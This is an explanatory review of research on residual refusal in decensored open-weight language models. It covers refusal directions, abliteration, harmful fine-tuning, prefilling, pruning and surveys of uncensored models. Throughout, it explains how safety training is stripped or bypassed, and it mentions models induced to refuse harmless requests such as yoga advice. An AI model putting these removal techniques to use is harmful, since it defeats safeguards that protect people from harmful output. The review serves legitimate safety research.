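# Which refusals survive when a language model is deliberately decensored, and why

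## How models learn to refuse, and what it means to remove refusal

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Developers train nearly all chat models to refuse requests they judge dangerous, illegal or abusive. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its learned parameters (its weights) and change them. Some people do this to make the model refuse less, which produces a decensored model. Decensored models often still refuse some requests, and researchers usually report this residual refusal as the share of harmful test prompts that the model declines.

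How well the remaining refusals indicate where a model's safety behavior is located depends on how the model learned to refuse and on what exactly decensoring removes.

### Where refusals come from

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in general text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained the 7-billion-parameter version on about 5.9 trillion tokens. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 billion more with an emphasis on long documents.

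Base training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce four more questions, as a worksheet would. It has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant, though the distinction is less sharp than the terms suggest. The Olmo developers, for example, deliberately mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training.

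Post-training teaches the base model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards answers that pass a check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, gets safety training during SFT and DPO. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million SFT prompts (5%) and about 27,000 of the 260,000 DPO prompts (10%) belong to the safety category. The RL data have no safety category. Instruct's SFT also began from a checkpoint of the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, which had already been trained on some 90,000 safety prompts.

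*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how these stages changed the 7-billion-parameter models' responses to SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. The rate was 8.9% for the Think checkpoint after SFT and 3.0% for the Instruct checkpoint after its own SFT. DPO then raised the rate, even though a tenth of its prompts concerned safety, and the final Instruct model ended at 3.9%. Most of the change therefore came during SFT, when the models learned to imitate example dialogues, and the later stages reversed a little of it.

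A model can have a low unsafe rate without having been taught to refuse. The 39% unsafe rate means that a model with no post-training failed to give harmful help on about six requests in ten. Most of those failures may not have been refusals, because the judge was looking for substantive assistance, and a base model that wanders off the subject provides none. Latif and colleagues also tested models that went straight from the Olmo base to reinforcement learning on data with no safety category. The unsafe rate was 10.3% after training on instruction-following tasks and 55.7% after training on general chat.

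SFT and DPO also seem to teach somewhat different things. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), SFT taught a model to phrase refusals more fluently in Hausa. Adding DPO cut its refusals of harmless prompts to 11% while it still refused every harmful one, but made the Hausa in its refusals poor again. The study summarizes this as SFT teaching a model how to refuse and DPO teaching it when. This result comes from one language and one setup, and the Olmo figures show that DPO can also make a model somewhat less safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three model families and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how the models compute refusal internally. Two models that refuse equally often may therefore do so by different means.

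### Activations, and a concept as a direction

Understanding what people remove requires knowing what happens while a model reads a prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens, and at each token position it keeps a list of numbers called activations, thousands of them in most current models. The list is a vector, so one can picture it as an arrow or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

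A transformer, the architecture behind these models, consists of several dozen layers, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Within a layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each position by itself. Leaving out some normalisation, a layer does this:

h_mid = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

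h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Each component adds to the vector without overwriting what is already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of transformers on this running total, called the residual stream. The name is unrelated to residual refusal. At any layer, the stream equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the components have added so far, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as the channel through which the parts of the model pass information to each other. The model picks its next token from the stream at the last position, after the last layer.

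Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in this space. A "truth direction", for example, is one along which activations for true statements tend to lie further than activations for false ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) collects such findings for truth, place and time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the idea, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. How far the idea extends is still an open question, but work on refusal needs only the weak version.

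The standard way to find a refusal direction is to average a model's activations over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 chat models and found that deleting the resulting direction suppressed most refusals. They used the name "refusal direction" to describe the effect of adding or deleting it, and allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or no easily named concept.

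### What the deletion does

Deleting a direction is a projection. Let h be an activation vector and r the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Then

h' = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much of r.

In two dimensions, let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and h = (11, −2). Then h·r = 6.6 − 1.6 = 5, and subtracting 5r = (3, 4) from h leaves h' = (8, −6). The component of h' along r is zero, because 8 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.8 = 0. The component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), is still 10, since 8.8 + 1.2 = 10 for h and 6.4 + 3.6 = 10 for h'. Both coordinates changed, but the operation removed only the component along r. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it would leave the components along the 4,095 directions orthogonal to r unchanged.

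This operation is called ablation, though the hobbyists and developers who use it to decensor models call it abliteration. They can apply it to the activations while the model runs or build it permanently into the weights. Arditi and colleagues show that the two methods are mathematically equivalent.

The direction r in the formula is estimated from a sample of prompts, and a poor estimate removes partly the wrong component and leaves some of the refusal signal behind. If the true direction and the estimate have a cosine of 0.9 (they point nearly the same way), a component that reads along the true direction still receives 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the original signal. The formula leaves orthogonal directions in the vector unchanged, but later layers take the altered vector as input, so the model's behaviour may still change in unintended ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested this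 with decision tasks that the unaltered models had never refused in 10,800 decisions. Abliteration still shifted the optimism of the answers in the same direction in both model families, and it raised expressed confidence in one family and lowered it in the other.

### Harmful fine-tuning

The other way to remove refusal is to train the model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls this harmful fine-tuning and notes that small, curated datasets suffice, with little loss of ordinary usefulness. Harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a case in which a Llama 2 chat model lost some of its safety from further training on grade-school mathematics.

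Ablation removes a single chosen direction from the model, while fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout it in whatever way makes the example answers more likely. A refusal that survives ablation therefore did not depend entirely on the deleted direction, whereas one that survives fine-tuning may only concern a kind of request that the examples never covered. Because the examples contain answers, fine-tuning can also teach a model facts as well as compliance, but ablation adds no new information.

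### Behaviour, and what lies under it

Suppose someone asks a decensored model to forge a doctor's certificate. The model may still have the disposition to refuse, and decline. It may have lost that disposition and write the certificate, but still identify the request as harmful if asked separately. Or it may try to comply but fail to produce a convincing certificate because it saw too few in training. Only the first case is a refusal, though the third can look just as safe from outside.

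Outside safety, too, a model can represent information without using it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on negated statements in every model he tested, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until post-training corrected the problem.

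For refusal, the most direct evidence comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Adding either one to the activations for a harmless request can make a model refuse, so they needed another test to tell the two apart. They appended a question to each request asking, in effect, whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as replies. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction switched the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". A reader objected in the comments on a LessWrong post of the same title that answering "No" is hardly a refusal. The researchers conceded that the refusal direction may have a quite shallow effect, producing the words of refusal regardless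 of what they mean in context.

Zhao and colleagues also report that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the internal signal that a request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found something similar for ablation. Deleting the refusal direction in Olmo 3 took the refusal rate from 25% to zero, but a probe could still read moral content from the activations without error, and the model's score at judging scenarios right or wrong hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). This is because only a tenth of the refusal direction's length lay within the part of the activation space that carried moral content, so the deletion could remove at most 1% of the squared length of any vector there. The model had little refusal to lose, but that doesn't affect the finding about recognition.

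These results make the phrase "removing safety" ambiguous. Both routes demonstrably remove the behaviour of refusing, but the recognition of harm that could support refusal largely stays, at least in the models tested so far. A decensored model that complies with a harmful request may represent the harm about as clearly as it did before.

Knowledge is harder to detect because the usual measurements don't separate it from the other two. Arditi and colleagues scored each response twice, once by searching for stock phrases of refusal and once with a classifier for harmful content. The phrase search counts a willing but useless answer as compliance, while the classifier labels it safe. Anyone who takes "not harmful" to mean "refused" will wrongly conclude that the model is disposed to refuse.

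### What leftover refusals could mean

In Olmo 3, the deletion left no refusals on the test prompts. When some refusals do survive a removal, we can infer only that the removal did not reach whatever produced them. Identifying that source, and so where safety is held in the model, takes a further argument. Researchers have offered four, which partly overlap.

One explanation for the refusals that survive decensoring is that safety is a thin layer, a way of responding that post-training adds late while leaving most of the model's knowledge and representations alone, and that the surviving refusals are remnants of this layer. A second is that refusal is spread over several internal mechanisms, so disabling one leaves the others working. A third is that refusal depends partly on pretraining, at a level the usual edits don't disturb. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), for instance, found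 that safety text near the end of pretraining did not make models refuse more after SFT but did help their refusals survive later training. A fourth is that most of the remaining refusals result from incomplete removal or poor measurement, and would disappear with a more thorough removal or a better judge.

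## What remains in decensored models

People share thousands of decensored models, mostly on Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models. Two surveys from 2025 tested samples of them. By the surveys' own counts, these models failed to comply with between 20% and 31% of harmful requests on average. Both figures fall below 20% if errors and full answers with disclaimers are not counted as refusals. It is much less certain which subjects the models still refuse most often.

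### How much refusal is left

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories (folders of model files). Many repositories hold copies, so there are fewer distinct models. He also searched for "roleplay", so the collection probably includes some models that nobody decensored. He tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on requests ranging from drug synthesis and phishing to practices that EU or Chinese rules forbid. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 18.8%.

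The published version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, released a month later, gives averages of 80.0% and 19.2% over 50 prompts. The most obvious change was the judge. Sokhansanj had labelled 300 responses himself, and the first judge matched his labels on compliance 89.0% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the second, so the later figures are better. By those figures, 20% of requests still didn't get a compliant answer. Gibberish and technical errors account for 3.2 percentage points of that, and refusals of all kinds for the remaining 17 or so.

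Decensored models vary widely around the average, with compliance ranging from 35% to 96% in the preprint's model-by-model results. Size doesn't explain the spread. The three altered models with 14 billion parameters complied with 88%, 67% and 59% of requests, while the largest model, with 70 billion, complied with 57%. The strictness of the original model doesn't explain it either. Unaltered Qwen2.5-32B complied with 12% of requests, and an abliterated version complied with 82%. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek complied with 41% before anyone altered it, but its decensored version reached 59%.

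The method of removal may matter more. A version of Qwen2.5-32B altered by both abliteration and fine-tuning complied with 96% of requests, 14 percentage points more than the version with abliteration alone. Most of the other highly compliant models also combined the two methods or were made by merging the weights of several models. But the 70-billion-parameter model that complied with 57% of requests is also advertised as combining both methods. It derives from Llama, and the altered Llama models were among the least compliant regardless of method. Twenty models are too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the original model.

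In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report a larger count of 11,598 "uncensored" models. They inferred each model's status from its description, training data and the models it came from. About three-quarters of these are compressed copies of other uncensored models. The count also includes models that needed no decensoring, such as the most downloaded entry, Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without moderation. If a model like that declines a request, the refusal isn't residual in the sense used here, because nobody tried to remove it.

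The team gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of these models and counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases. By this measure, 30.7% of responses were refusals, compared with 76.9% for censored models. The rate was higher for abliterated models (32.0%) than for those made by training or fine-tuning (22.4%), with a dozen models sampled for each method.

A phrase search, however, counts a full answer as a refusal if it comes with the wrong sort of disclaimer. The harmfulness scores from the same study indicate that this happened often. GPT-4o rated responses from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and the uncensored models averaged 4.24. Suppose that every refusal scored 1 and every other response scored the maximum of 5. If refusals made up a share r of the responses, then

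average score = 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r

An average of 4.24 means that refusals made up at most 19% of the responses, even though the phrase search flagged 31%. The share would be 19% if every other response scored 5, and lower if some scored less. This assumes that the average includes refusals, which seems likely because the censored models averaged only 1.94.

The same calculation gives a ceiling of 17% for the abliterated models and 14% for the fine-tuned ones, so much of the gap between the two methods may come from wording. Lin and colleagues took their 227 phrases from scripts that people use to filter refusals out of training data. A model fine-tuned on filtered data has seen few of those phrases and may avoid them even when it declines, whereas an abliterated model has had no such training.

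The models in both surveys may already be dated. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and counts 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. The thousands of repositories therefore represent far fewer separate attempts to remove refusal. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The copies sit on other accounts and sites, so they remain available when someone takes down the original. They also seem to inherit most of the original's behaviour. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models gave answers free of refusal phrases 68.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the models they came from.

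Both surveys had stopped collecting models by September 2025, so their figures may also not describe the decensored models that people download now. 10a Labs reports that people released about 89 original altered models a month until an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. By early 2026, over half of new originals were made with that tool.

### Which subjects keep it

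In the surveys, decensored models refuse more often on some subjects than on others, but the subjects with more refusals don't match well from one survey to the next. A consistent pattern would be a clue to where the remaining refusals come from.

In the published version of Sokhansanj's study, compliance rose least for requests involving bias and stereotypes. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost zero to more than 75%. He suggests that people who decensor models care less about permitting bias than about other things. The result may also partly reflect how he scored the answers. For example, he asked the models why women are biologically less suited to leadership roles in technology. An accurate answer would reject the premise, and the judge could count that as a failure to comply even though the model had not refused.

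Sokhansanj also sorted the prompts by region. In every family of altered models, compliance was lowest on the general prompts, which cover drugs, self-harm, hate and conspiracy theories, and higher on prompts about specific EU or Chinese rules. Llama derivatives complied with 35% of the general prompts and 56% of the Chinese ones. For Mistral derivatives the figures were 76% and 94%. The general prompts concern harms that nearly every developer trains against, so models may keep more refusal where they had more training to begin with. But there are only a dozen general prompts, and several of them are about bias, so this may be the same finding in another form. (Political refusals raise questions of their own.)

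The results from Lin and colleagues cover eleven subjects. The table shows the share of responses from uncensored models that contained a refusal phrase, and the highest share of refusals consistent with the harmfulness scores, by the calculation above.

| Subject of the request | Contained a refusal phrase | Refusals at most |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 60% | 30% |
| Tailored financial advice | 47% | 36% |
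| Hate, insults and violence | 47% | 13% |
| Child abuse | 34% | 29% |
| Physical harm | 32% | 31% |
| Privacy violations | 24% | 14% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 14% |
| Fraud and deception | 21% | 13% |
| Economic harm | 20% | 11% |
| Political campaigning | 19% | 10% |
| Malware | 11% | 9% |

Adult content keeps by far the most refusal when refusals are counted by phrases alone. This is odd, because erotic role-play is one of the uses that the makers of these models advertise most often. Using the harmfulness scores halves the figure. It also moves hate speech from near the top of the list to the lower half, so many of the responses that looked like refusals there must have contained hateful material. The figures for child abuse and physical harm barely change. The second column gives only upper limits, so it can't establish that these two subjects keep the most refusal, but it does show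 that the ranking by phrases is unreliable. Financial advice may have a high upper limit because most financial advice isn't harmful.

Some of the pattern also predates decensoring. Censored models answered adult requests least often (15%) and malware requests more often than those on most other subjects (30%). Each row of the table is based on five prompts, so a couple of unusually worded requests could move a subject several places in the ranking.

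In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) abliterated 24 open models with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion parameters. They measured refusal before and after on 360 harmful prompts from established benchmarks, with at least 50 prompts per subject. Refusal fell by an average of 22.3 percentage points for misinformation, 15.5 for cybercrime, 14.0 for harassment, 13.3 for chemical and biological harms, 12.3 for other illegal activities and 8.2 for copyright.

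The edit targeted cybersecurity, so these averages don't rank subjects neutrally. The researchers, who work at a security company, wanted models that would help with authorised hacking and still refuse other things. They estimated the refusal direction from pairs of harmful and harmless cybersecurity prompts and kept the edit partial. Even so, refusals fell more on misinformation than on cybercrime. Hadetskyi and colleagues speculate that refusals on some subjects take a smaller change to remove. A small fall also doesn't necessarily mean that many refusals remain. Kimi K2, the largest of the 24 models, refused only half of the copyright requests before the edit, so its refusals had less room to fall there than on other subjects.

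The loss of refusals varied more between models than between subjects. Qwen3-8B lost up to 38.9 points of refusal and Qwen3-14B only 1.4, though they belong to the same family and had the same type of safety training. Mistral-Large lost none with this edit. The researchers add that other tools can abliterate Mistral-Large, but that doing so removes its refusals on every subject.

Refusals differed most clearly by subject in Kimi K2. On prompts that the researchers wrote, the unaltered model refused every harmful request. After the edit, it refused 7% of those about cybersecurity, 44% about privacy, 56% about illegal goods, 75% about violence, 88% about misinformation and 100% about explicit content. The edit seems to have removed most of the refusals about cybersecurity and left those about other subjects partly or wholly in place.

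A partial explanation comes from five of the models, in which the team estimated a separate refusal direction for each subject and measured how closely the directions aligned. The directions for illegal goods and violence had a cosine of 0.94, so deleting either would leave only about 12% of the signal along the other (1 − 0.94²). The cybersecurity direction was less aligned with the others, with cosines of 0.56 to 0.70, so deleting it would leave between 51% and 69% of the signal for another subject. An edit aimed at cybersecurity could therefore leave much of the refusal on other subjects intact. These alignments don't explain why misinformation lost the most refusal across the 24 models.

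The Kimi K2 result also depends heavily on the test prompts. The same edit reduced refusal of cybercrime requests from 100% to 7% on the researchers' own prompts, but only from 88% to 51% on the benchmark prompts. Hadetskyi and colleagues observed that the edited models complied less the further a request was from the prompts used to find the direction. Some refusals that seem to survive because of their subject may therefore survive just because those prompts included no similar requests.

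The evidence that refusals survive on a stable set of subjects is therefore weak. Kimi K2 kept all its refusals on explicit content, but the edit targeted something else and at most 16 prompts covered that subject. Publicly available decensored versions of Kimi K2 refuse between 0% and 20% of prompts on every subject. Many refusals on bias survive in one survey, while the result for hate speech in the other depends on the scoring, and harassment is in the middle of the 24-model results. Few refusals on malware or political persuasion survive in the survey by Lin and colleagues, which fits the large drops for cybercrime and misinformation, but the results agree on little else. A better test would apply a general-purpose removal method to many models, use enough prompts on each subject, and have people check the answers.

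### What form it takes

The surviving refusals often lack a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The judge in Sokhansanj's preprint had separate labels for a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation and what he calls a diversion. In a diversion, the model answers a safer question than the one asked. If someone asks for false information about how to vote, the model may supply the correct procedure. A phrase search can easily miss a diversion because the response may contain no words of refusal.

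He counts partial answers as compliance, such as a few vague sentences in response to a request for a dangerous recipe. In his table, the 20 altered models on average answered about 64% of requests in full and about 10% in part. Of two models that each complied with 88% of requests, one answered 86% in full and the other 73%. The vaguer model may be withholding information or may just know less, and the compliance rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

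Disclaimers cause the opposite problem. A decensored model may provide everything the user asked for and add that the request is unethical or that an AI shouldn't help with it. Such disclaimers probably account for many of the flagged responses in the survey by Lin and colleagues. For someone worried about misuse, these answers are not refusals, but they are still relevant to explaining what decensoring leaves behind, since the model has kept some of the language of refusal after losing the behaviour.

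Refusal can also appear in a model's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Hadetskyi and colleagues deleted this text before searching for refusal phrases, because some models reason about whether to refuse and then comply, and the search would have counted those responses as refusals. Deleting the text is right for measuring behaviour, but it discards evidence about recognition. A model that reasons about whether to refuse and then helps has apparently still identified the request as one it might refuse, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model's internal signal of harm largely survives harmful fine-tuning.

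In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) examined how an edit can change one form of refusal into another. By "register" they mean the wording and framing of a refusal, not the decision to refuse. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model that tends to reject harmful requests by calling them dangerous or illegal. When users ask about its hidden instructions, it more often mentions that it is a language model.

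The two researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of simpler components, to find internal features associated with each kind of refusal. They then switched off the features for one kind at a time. For questions about the model itself, the refusal rate, measured with a classifier that detects refusal wording, fell from 100% to 35%, which looks like a fairly successful removal.

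A language-model judge, however, labelled 13 of the 20 answers as formal refusals and 7 as deflections before the edit, and 8 as formal refusals, 10 as deflections and 2 as neither afterwards. The edit mostly removed the formal wording, since 18 of the 20 answers still avoided the question. The average score on a compliance scale from 0 to 5 rose by only 0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero.

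The results differed for harmful requests. When Khindkar and Povarova switched off the corresponding features in the same layer, formal refusals fell from 100% to 70%, but only 5% of answers became deflections and 25% were neither. Compliance rose by 0.85 on the same scale, and this time the interval excluded zero. The same type of edit in a later layer left 75% formal refusals, 15% deflections and 10% neither. Gemma then often stopped using the first person ("I cannot provide instructions") and gave warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". In other answers it discussed the legality and risks of the request without directly helping with it.

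They also tried changing the register of a refusal without removing it. They took questions about Gemma's hidden instructions, which it already declined, and added the direction that separates harmful requests from neutral ones. Gemma still declined, but words about harm and safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced 1.13 to 2.16. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much weaker effect. When the researchers turned up the features for harmful content on ordinary questions, the model refused 8 of 50, and in one case described learning a language as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

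The wording of a refusal can therefore change while the decision to refuse stays the same, at least in Gemma. A smaller Gemma model showed the same shift in vocabulary, but the researchers didn't test any other family. Their word list also includes stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the measured shift is towards those phrases rather than towards talk of harm. Switching off selected features is also a narrower intervention than the abliteration and fine-tuning behind most community models, so we can't infer from the experiment how often those models deflect.

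## The view that safety is a thin layer added after pretraining

Many researchers think that post-training teaches a model to refuse while changing little else about it. A change that small should be easy to undo, which would explain why people can decensor models so cheaply and why the decensored models otherwise behave much like the originals.

Researchers have measured how thin the safety layer is by how many directions in the residual stream refusal depends on, how many tokens of an answer safety training affects, how many weights it needs, and how quickly further training reverses it. The layer could be thin by one measure and not by another.

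### One direction in the residual stream

The founding result comes from Arditi and colleagues, who introduced ablation of the refusal direction. They tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. At every layer of each model, and at each formatting token between the user's instruction and the reply, they computed the difference between average activations, which gave many candidate directions. They kept the one that best suppressed refusal when deleted and best induced it when added, provided it otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

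They then tested the chosen direction by deleting it and by adding it. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. Deleting the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction to the activations at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions that they normally answer, from a set of 100. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

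The second test matters because deleting a direction can stop a behaviour by breaking something the behaviour relies on. Adding the direction was enough to produce refusal, so Arditi and colleagues call it both necessary and sufficient.

The deletion did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the kinds of questions models refuse.

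Results were less consistent on a harder test. The team ran six of the edited models on 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, and used HarmBench's classifier to count successful harmful answers. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

| Model after ablation | Harmful answers with system prompt | Harmful answers without it |
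|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Even after losing its refusal direction, the largest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests when its system prompt was in place. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, but the team's further analysis suggested that the wording doesn't explain the whole difference between the models. In practice the prompt offers little protection, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. But the result complicates the claim that refusal depends on one direction, since written instructions apparently kept these models from helping even after that direction was removed. Some of the other responses may also have been poor answers rather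 than refusals.

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as proof that such a direction exists, and say their method for finding it is probably not the best.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Refusals also tend to start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mainly changes these openings and leaves the rest of the answer much as the base model would have written it.

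To test this, they compared the two models' predictions one token at a time. At each position *k* in an answer, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let P(v) be the probability that the safety-trained ("aligned") model gives to token v, and Q(v) the probability that the base model gives to it, when both have read the same request and the same first *k* − 1 tokens of an answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at that position is

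D = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as they diverge.

Suppose that only two tokens can open the answer to a harmful request, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and the aligned model 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence at the first position is

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.80) = 1.557 − 0.074 ≈ 1.48.

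Now suppose that the answer has begun with "Sure" and that the next token is either "here" or "but". The base model gives these 0.90 and 0.10, and the aligned model 0.85 and 0.15. The divergence at the second position is

0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) = −0.049 + 0.061 ≈ 0.012,

which is about 120 times smaller. Left to itself, the aligned model writes "Sure, here" only 1.7% of the time (0.02 × 0.85), against 72% for the base model. But if someone else supplies the word "Sure", the aligned model continues with "here" 85% of the time, nearly as often as the base model.

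Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers and measured the divergence along each answer. In both models, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

The researchers also showed that a base model can look safe if its answer starts the right way. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same words cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0% in the Gemma base model. Models learn in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only has to make that opening likely.

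The reverse also works, though less completely. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and when given forty tokens, 57.0%. Even with forty tokens, then, 43% of its answers were not counted as harmful. Safety training doesn't explain all of that 43%, because the base model's own rate of harmful answers was only 68.6%, and the judge counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score.

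Ordinary training methods seem to favour this outcome. People don't write example dialogues in which the assistant gives half a harmful answer and then refuses. When training rewards a model's own answers, its answers to harmful requests soon all begin with a refusal, so the model is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. Earlier tokens largely determine what comes next, so later positions contribute only small gradients (the signals used to update the weights), and most of the learning happens at the start of the answer.

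Harmful fine-tuning also appears to undo safety training at the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions changed most at those first few tokens. The team then repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the predictions for the opening tokens, strongest over the first five. The rate reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for the full training run without the penalty. The penalty can't protect an open model, because anyone decensoring it would leave the penalty out, but the comparison is good evidence that much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning comes from changes to the opening tokens.

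Token depth describes where in an answer the effect of safety training shows. It doesn't indicate where in the network a model computes that effect, since even the first token passes through every layer.

### A small part of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for the weights responsible for safety in two Llama 2 chat models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored each weight by how much it mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions, then picked out the weights that ranked high for the first but not the second. Setting these weights to zero, less than 3% of the total, made the 7-billion-parameter model stop refusing almost entirely. They got a similar result by breaking each weight matrix into simpler components, called ranks,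 and removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 (about 2.5%).

The edited models kept an average accuracy above 0.50 on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 0.58 before editing. The researchers call this a mild loss, but random guessing would score about 0.38, so a model that scores 0.50 has lost around 40% of its margin over guessing.

The result also depended heavily on the selection step. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal without first excluding those needed for ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than chance. So the weights most important to refusal include many that the model needs for language in general. The 3% figure is the share of weights one has to remove to stop refusal, and more weights than that take part in it.

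*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examined what safety training adds. The experiments mostly used small models trained on an artificial language in which each instruction combines an operation with an object. Neither part is unsafe alone, just as "design" is harmless in "design a bicycle" and "bomb" is harmless in "the history of bombs". The models learned to give an empty response to unsafe combinations.

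Let ΔW be the weights after safety training minus the weights before it. Jain and colleagues found that ΔW wrote mostly to directions that the original weights hardly used, so the two were nearly orthogonal. It also responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. They then built models with the weights

W + α ΔW,

where W is the original matrix. Raising α from 0 to 1 made the models separate unsafe inputs from safe ones more and more clearly. Raising it above 1 could make refusal stronger still without hurting performance on safe inputs.

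This is close to a literal picture of a thin layer, in which safety training adds a small component that acts on unsafe inputs and has little effect on others. It would also explain why some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) succeed. The successful ones produced activations resembling those of safe inputs, so the added component had little effect on them. The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but they compared base models with chat models, so the weight differences reflect everything learned in post-training, not only safety.

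### Reverting towards pretraining

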